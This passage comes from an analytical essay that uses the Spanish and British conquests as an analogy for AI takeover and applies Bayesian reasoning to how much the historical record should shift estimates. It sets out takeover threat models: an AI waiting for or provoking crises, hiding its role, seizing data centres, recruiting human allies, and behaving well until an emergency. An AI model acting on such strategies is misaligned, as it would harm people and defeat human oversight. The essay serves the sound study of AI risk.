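Software cannot catch a biological disease, so AI systems would be more fully immune than the Spaniards, some of whom fell ill in America. This is the best argument that the condition could recur in a new form. However, the tribe in Barnett's example can feed itself, whereas an AI system would depend on people for electricity and chips as long as they run the power stations and chip factories. A pandemic during that period would disrupt the AI's own supplies. Shulman made the related point to Patel that mass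 death would temporarily leave fewer people to build robots.

Modern societies also understand how diseases spread, so by Barnett's reasoning about blame, an epidemic should divide them less than it divided the Aztecs or the Incas. Most European states survived the Black Death, although nobody understood the disease. On this record, severe disease would be neither necessary nor sufficient for AI takeover, but Barnett is right that it deserves study as a danger in itself.

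Succession crises look less likely to help an AI than they helped Pizarro, because most modern states have rules about who takes over when a leader dies or is captured. Miller imagines an AI seizing a summit of world leaders and forcing them to surrender, much as Cortés seized Moctezuma. But a captive ruler is of limited use, as in Mexico and France, unless his officials keep obeying him, as they did in Peru. A state today that concentrated all its authority in one leader would be more vulnerable, especially if an AI could imitate his orders without capturing him.

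### Waiting for the right moment, or making one

Pizarro happened to land as a civil war was ending, but an attacker who could choose the timing would need less luck.

Suppose that a country is in a suitable crisis one year in twenty, and that crises are independent across years and countries. An attacker who must strike one country in a particular year has a 5% chance of finding it in crisis. One who can wait up to twenty years has a 64% chance. One who must strike this year but can choose among fifty such countries has a 92% chance of finding at least one in crisis. Unlike any conquistador, AI systems could be present in many countries at once. But a crisis in one country would give an AI only a regional opening, and favourable conditions in all the major powers at the same time would be much rarer.

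Miller's essay is mainly about the risks of waiting to attack. European power in the Americas was growing, so over a longer period the Aztecs had no realistic chance against a determined colonisation. Cortés could have waited for better odds, but another European might have conquered the Aztecs first, so he attacked while he could still lose. Miller thinks AI systems that expect competition from other AIs might also strike too early. They might seize lightly defended resources such as data centres, or seek human allies so they could move sooner. He concludes that people might defeat the first AI systems that try to conquer them, but admits that this depends on several assumptions, including that rival AIs exist with different interests and that none of them quickly gains an overwhelming lead.

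Joe Carlsmith has analysed the decision to attempt a takeover more generally. If an AI system could take over easily and by many routes, almost any ambitious goal might make the attempt worthwhile. If its chance of success were well below certainty, it would also have to weigh how bad failure would be and how much it could achieve peacefully. A crisis that raised its chances could change its decision. A system might therefore behave well in ordinary times and differently in an emergency, so its good record would be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

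An attacker can also help create the conditions it needs, as the East India Company did at the court of Bengal. But disruption can backfire. The massacre by Cortés's garrison united Tenochtitlan against him, and Albuquerque's attack on Malacca helped turn the Ming court against the Portuguese. An AI that provoked a crisis would risk giving divided people a common enemy, unless it could hide its role.

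Favourable conditions are more likely to recur if the attacker can wait for them or help create them, provided that it can stay hidden and has no rivals forcing it to hurry. But the more a forecast relies on an AI creating those conditions, the less the conquests support it. Pizarro's success shows what a small force can do in the middle of a civil war, but it isn't evidence that an AI could start one.

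### From one region to the whole world

No recorded conquest covered the whole world. Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew one empire, the Company took one province in eight years and most of a subcontinent over the following century, and Albuquerque took ports. The participant who doubted that conquest pays for itself found this puzzling, because if conquering one region makes it easier to conquer the next, somebody should have conquered the whole world.

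Kokotajlo replied that having money makes it easier to get more, yet nobody owns all the world's money. He thought most conquests strengthen the conqueror, but empires become harder to run as they grow. Messages take longer to arrive, more languages make communication harder, and rulers have less reason to stay united when their enemies are distant or weak. Another participant had found that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and split in a war of succession within a generation.

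These limits might not apply to AI systems. Copies of one system would share a language, could exchange messages almost instantly, and might have no disputes over succession. The limit on the size of human empires also seems to have risen as communications improved, since the British Empire ruled more than 400 million people in the early twentieth century. But it never covered more than about a quarter of humanity, and it broke up within a few decades. It is also unknown whether many copies of an AI would stay loyal to a common aim, because their circumstances and instructions would differ.

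Regional conquerors also benefited from the indifference of outsiders, which an AI attempting a global takeover would lack. The Mughals did not see Portuguese victories at sea as a threat to themselves. No Asian power had any reason to care about Tenochtitlan, and after the city fell the Spaniards never faced a coalition of powerful outside states trying to reverse the conquest. If an AI system openly took over one country, every other government would have reason to fear being next. Some might hesitate or bargain, as cities in the Valley of Mexico did while they waited to see who would win. But the remaining states would still have armies, factories and probably nuclear weapons, and they could try to reverse the takeover or cut off the AI's hardware.

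## How far the record should move a probability

A forecaster who accepts this history still has to decide how much it should change her estimate of the chance of AI takeover. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. She multiplies her starting odds (the chance that the hypothesis is true divided by the chance that it is false) by this ratio to get her new odds. If the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is one and her estimate doesn't change.

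The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example from a criminal trial. A suspect's blood matches blood from the crime scene, and 5% of unrelated people would also match. A match is practically certain if he left the blood, so it is 20 times more probable than if he did not. If he had a 1% chance of being the source before the test, or odds of 1 to 99, the match raises the odds to 20 to 99, which is about 17%. Answering 95% because only 5% of unrelated people match is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of a match if he is not the source with the chance that he is not the source if he matches.

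The same mistake is easy to make with conquests. Cortés's victory doesn't show that small forces usually win, even though his victory would be unsurprising if they did.

The three examples below apply likelihood ratios and related sums to the conquests. Every input in them is illustrative, and none is a measurement.

### Testing the rule about superior force

The first example compares the rule Kokotajlo set out to disprove, that a force must outweigh its opponents to overthrow them, with the hypothesis that a modest edge plus allies can be enough. Suppose the record of conquests has a probability of 0.01 under the rule and 0.9 under the alternative. The first probability is 0.01 rather than zero to allow for rare exceptions and for chroniclers who got the numbers badly wrong.

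The likelihood ratio is then 90 to 1. Someone who began at even odds ends up about 99% confident that a side with a modest edge and allies can win, and someone who began at 10% ends up at about 91%. A ratio this large brings people with quite different starting views close to agreement.

The wording of the rule matters more. If the rule requires superior force only by the final battle and counts allies, the record might have a probability of 0.5 under that rule. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1.8, and a person who starts at 50% moves only to 64%.

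Being 99% sure that a small force can win is also very different from giving AI takeover a 99% chance. Suppose takeover has a 5% chance if a modest edge can be enough and a 1% chance if it can't. A forecaster who thinks the two cases are equally likely starts at 3%. If the conquests make her 99% sure that a modest edge can be enough, her forecast rises by only two percentage points, to almost 5%. If the two chances were 50% and 1%, the same update would take her from about 25.5% to 49.5%. She can't learn from the conquests which pair of chances to use.

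She should also check that she hasn't already counted the evidence. Most people who forecast AI takeover had heard of Cortés long before they thought about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) points out that the facts in an analogy are usually already part of a person's background knowledge, so strictly speaking they cannot raise her probability again. If she set her estimate with the conquests in mind, rereading about them should not change it. But someone who relied on the rule had evidently not taken the conquests into account, so she should still correct her estimate.

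### One success in twenty attempts

The second example shows why knowing that someone succeeded is weak evidence about the success rate. If 20 independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 12% chance that they all fail and an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a 50% chance, at least one success is almost certain. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely, and then learned only that at least one attempt had succeeded, should therefore raise their probability for the higher rate from 50% to about 53%.

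A full count is far more informative.

| What we learn about 20 attempts | Probability if the rate is 10% | Probability if the rate is 50% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeded | 0.88 | Nearly 1 | 1.14 to 1 for the 50% rate |
| Exactly 3 succeeded | 0.19 | 0.0011 | About 175 to 1 for the 10% rate |
| Exactly 10 succeeded | 0.0000064 | 0.18 | About 27,000 to 1 for the 50% rate |

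"Small forces have sometimes won" is true in every row. Someone who stops there has thrown away nearly all the information about the rate.

### Linked attempts and disputed counts

The ratios in the table hold only if the attempts are independent, meaning that knowing one attempt's outcome would not help us predict another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal evidence describes a murder trial in which a witness assumed independence without checking. Sally Clark, a British woman, was tried after two of her infant sons died within a few years of each other. A paediatrician testified that a child in a family like hers had a 1 in 8,543 chance of dying from sudden infant death syndrome, and he multiplied that figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The jury convicted her of murder, and an appeal court later reversed the verdict. The multiplication was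 unsound because genes or surroundings that the brothers shared could have raised the risk for both.

Kokotajlo argues that three huge conquests from one small region cannot be a coincidence, but how unlikely the coincidence would be depends on whether the conquests were independent. If each conqueror had a 10% chance and the three were independent, all three would succeed one time in a thousand. But Pizarro could learn from Cortés. If the first success raised the chances of the other two to 50% each, all three would succeed one time in 40.

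Kokotajlo could welcome this, since he thinks shared experience helped make the conquerors so effective. But it means the three victories are closer to one test of Iberian methods than to three, and the same is true of the failures of veterans who took those methods to Florida and Yucatán. If four linked attempts gave only as much information as one independent attempt, the ratio of 175 to 1 would shrink to its fourth root, about 3.6 to 1.

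The definition of what counts as an attempt can change the result even more. The earlier count of five successes in eleven campaigns would favour a 50% rate over a 10% rate by about 92 to 1. Adding the ten further starved parties that Kokotajlo's guess implies leaves the successes unchanged but makes the count five in 21, which favours the 10% rate by almost 4 to 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that doctors can often measure how frequently a medical test comes out positive in people with and without a disease. Two doctors who disagree about how likely a patient is to be ill can therefore still agree on how strongly a positive result supports the diagnosis. But nobody can rerun the sixteenth century to measure how often a historical record like ours would occur. Bayesian calculations from that record are useful mainly because they show which input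 an argument depends on.

### With and without the enabling conditions

An overall success rate can also hide large differences between groups. According to the encyclopedia's entry on Bayes' theorem, about 0.87% of Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year. Among people aged 75 and over the figure was 8.2%, and among everyone else it works out at 0.4%. The national rate is an average of these two rates, weighted by group size, so it would be too low as a forecast for a retirement home.

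The success rate of past conquests is also an average of this kind. It combines invasions helped by conditions such as a civil war or an epidemic with invasions that had no such help. To apply the record to AI, a forecaster has to separate the two groups and then ask how often such conditions would hold for AI.

Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of success when the enabling conditions hold and a 1% chance when they don't. If the conditions hold a tenth of the time, the overall chance is a tenth of 30% plus nine-tenths of 1%, or about 4%. If they hold four-fifths of the time, it is about 24%. Two forecasters could agree entirely about the history and still differ by a factor of six because they disagree about how often the conditions will recur.

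Kokotajlo and Barnett's dispute over smallpox is about the 1% figure for the chance of winning without help. Kokotajlo thought Cortés's chance without the disease was definitely above 10%. The table shows the effect of replacing 1% with 10%.

| Chance of success without the conditions | Total if they hold a tenth of the time | Total if they hold four-fifths of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 24% |
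| 10% | 12% | 26% |

If helpful conditions are rare, the dispute about smallpox triples the estimate. If they are common, it hardly matters who is right.

"A tenth of the time" has to mean a tenth of attempts. That may differ greatly from a tenth of years if attackers can wait for a crisis. The example also treats the conditions as either all present or all absent, although some are more likely to recur for AI than others.

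### When a shared feature supports a prediction

All of this assumes that an AI system's bid for power belongs in the same class as Cortés's. One way to decide is to count similarities. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, held that if two things share nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they share another is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy objects that there is no settled way to count properties, and that the known ones are not a random sample because advocates pick out the similarities and critics pick out the differences.

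Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote that entry, proposes two tests instead. The shared features must have a clear connection to the outcome in the known case, and there must be no reason to think the connection would fail in the new one. In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) says the key issue is whether the differences between the cases play an essential part in that connection. Even a striking difference does not weaken the analogy if it plays no part in the connection.

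If Cortés won because rival states lent him their armies, the fact that an AI system has no body or horse doesn't weaken the comparison. The comparison would depend on whether the AI faced a divided society in which armed factions wanted outside help. An AI's reliance on computers that other people own might be a serious difference, because the owners could switch it off and Moctezuma had no such power over Cortés. If Cortés instead won because smallpox killed his opponents and spared his men, an AI system that found plenty of willing allies but no epidemic would lack what produced the victory. Barnett made much the same point when he told Kokotajlo to get the causes right first.

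The comparison with conquest only partly passes Bartha's first test. Historians can explain how local allies contributed to each success, but they cannot say how much disease contributed to the victories in the Americas. As long as AI depends on hardware that humans run, that dependence is the most obvious difference that could make the comparison fail the second test.

Passing both tests would still not establish a probability. Bartha distinguishes two meanings of "plausible", having a certain probability and deserving investigation, and his tests are for the second. Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*, says Bartha thinks an argument from analogy can persuade us that a conclusion is plausible but can never give it much support. The conquests therefore support Kokotajlo's published conclusion well if it means that takeover by a small AI deserves investigation, but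 much less well if it is meant to raise our estimate of the probability.

In discussing the conquest analogy, Kokotajlo points to how modest the conclusion is, and Barnett to how much the comparison leaves unexplained. Philosophers disagreed in a similar way about an older analogy. In 1785 Thomas Reid reasoned that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Susan Stebbing, writing in 1933, found the argument suggestive because it claimed so little. Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

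Later discoveries weakened Reid's analogy and then partly restored it. As Easwaran recounts, scientists found that Mars lacked liquid water and other features that seem essential to life on Earth, and later that it probably had them billions of years ago. The discovery of life in Antarctic ice and rocks showed that cold was not a decisive difference. If life began in tide pools, however, the small size of Mars's moons might be a decisive difference. The analogy helped researchers decide what to look for, though it never showed that Mars had life. The conquests could likewise help researchers decide what to study about AI, such as whether armed factions would accept an AI's help and how long an AI would need human industry.

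John Norton, another philosopher, doubts that general tests for analogies can succeed. He thinks each analogy must rest on a particular fact that holds in both cases. Galileo, for example, inferred that the moon has mountains from points of light beyond the edge of its sunlit part. The inference was justified because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. Bartha objects that people often use an analogy to find out whether such a fact exists, so they cannot always start from one.

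How societies divided under pressure during the conquests is a better guide to AI takeover than what the invaders were like. Human factions sometimes accept a dangerous outsider's help against a rival they hate, and in an AI takeover the people deciding whether to accept would still be human. Facts about the conquerors are much less likely to carry over. Spanish captains wanted gold and titles, could not copy themselves and answered to a king, and an AI system might differ from them in all of these respects.

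A forecaster can include her doubt about the comparison in her estimate. Suppose the record suggests a 24% chance of success if AI belongs in the same class as past conquests, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. Her overall estimate then depends on what she would believe without the record. If that is 2%, her overall estimate is 13%. If it is 60%, because she expects AI to have a far greater advantage than any conquistador had, her overall estimate is 42%. Doubting the comparison moves her towards her other estimate, which may be higher or lower than 24%.

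### What a missing condition proves

Critics of the conquest argument are mistaken if they argue that the conquests are no evidence at all because they fall far short of showing that takeover is likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of mistake the defence attorney's fallacy. In the blood example, suppose the town has 10,000 people, of whom about 500 would match by coincidence. The defence lawyer calls the match worthless because his client has only about one chance in 500 of being the source. But before the test his client had one chance in 10,000, so the match has made him about 20 times more likely to be the source.

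Another mistake is to count a precedent as evidence against AI takeover because AI would lack the conditions that enabled it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to the claim that an AI takeover is likely to succeed. She thinks the conquests are twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so she moves to 18%. A critic then persuades her that the Spanish victories depended on an epidemic that AI would not have, and that the conquests are therefore irrelevant. She now thinks they are equally probable either way, so she returns to 10%. She has no reason to go lower, because the critic has removed evidence for the claim without giving her any evidence against it.

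To push her below 10%, the critic needs evidence that is more probable if takeover would fail than if it would succeed. An AI system's dependence on chips that people make might qualify. He could also use the third example, where learning that the conditions will be absent cuts the estimate from 4% to 1%. But the 1% was an assumption, and defending it would take more than showing that smallpox helped Cortés. He would have to show that attackers without such help nearly always fail, and that AI systems would have no other advantage to take its place. The first claim is hard to show because the East India Company won at Plassey without the help of an epidemic.

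The absence of the condition would rule out takeover only if every possible route required it. Four conquests cannot establish that for AI. At most, they could show that human invaders with sixteenth- or eighteenth-century weapons needed a certain kind of help.

A critic who thinks AI systems are too unlike conquistadors for the victories to count also has to set aside the defeats. Fever ruined Barreto's expedition to Mutapa, but disease is not a risk for software. De Soto found no empire to seize in North America, so his failure is weak evidence about a modern state with a capital and a treasury.

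### Whether an AI system would try

The conquests are evidence about the chance that an attempt succeeds. To forecast AI takeover by this route, a forecaster must multiply that chance by the chance that an attempt happens. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI system will make an attempt and a 24% chance that an attempt would succeed. Her total is 1.2%. Another forecaster, who puts those chances at 50% and 4%, gets 2%, even though he thinks an attempt is only one-sixth as likely to succeed.

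We cannot use histories of conquest to estimate how likely AI systems are to attempt a takeover, because those histories cover only expeditions that set out. Spanish adventurers hoped for gold, and the crown was willing to license them. Whether AI systems will seek power depends instead on how people build and use them, so the evidence has to come from studying those systems.

Carlsmith's 40% figure is close to an estimate of how likely a takeover attempt is to succeed, so the conquests are at least relevant to it. They have no bearing on the view that there will be no takeover because no AI will try.

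The two chances may rise and fall together, since an AI system that could judge its prospects would be more likely to act when they were good. There could also be more than one attempt, and one success would be enough because takeover is irreversible by definition. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 4% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be about 56%. But the attempts would probably not be independent, because people would have a strong reason to tighten their defences after the first failure, and later AI systems could study it.
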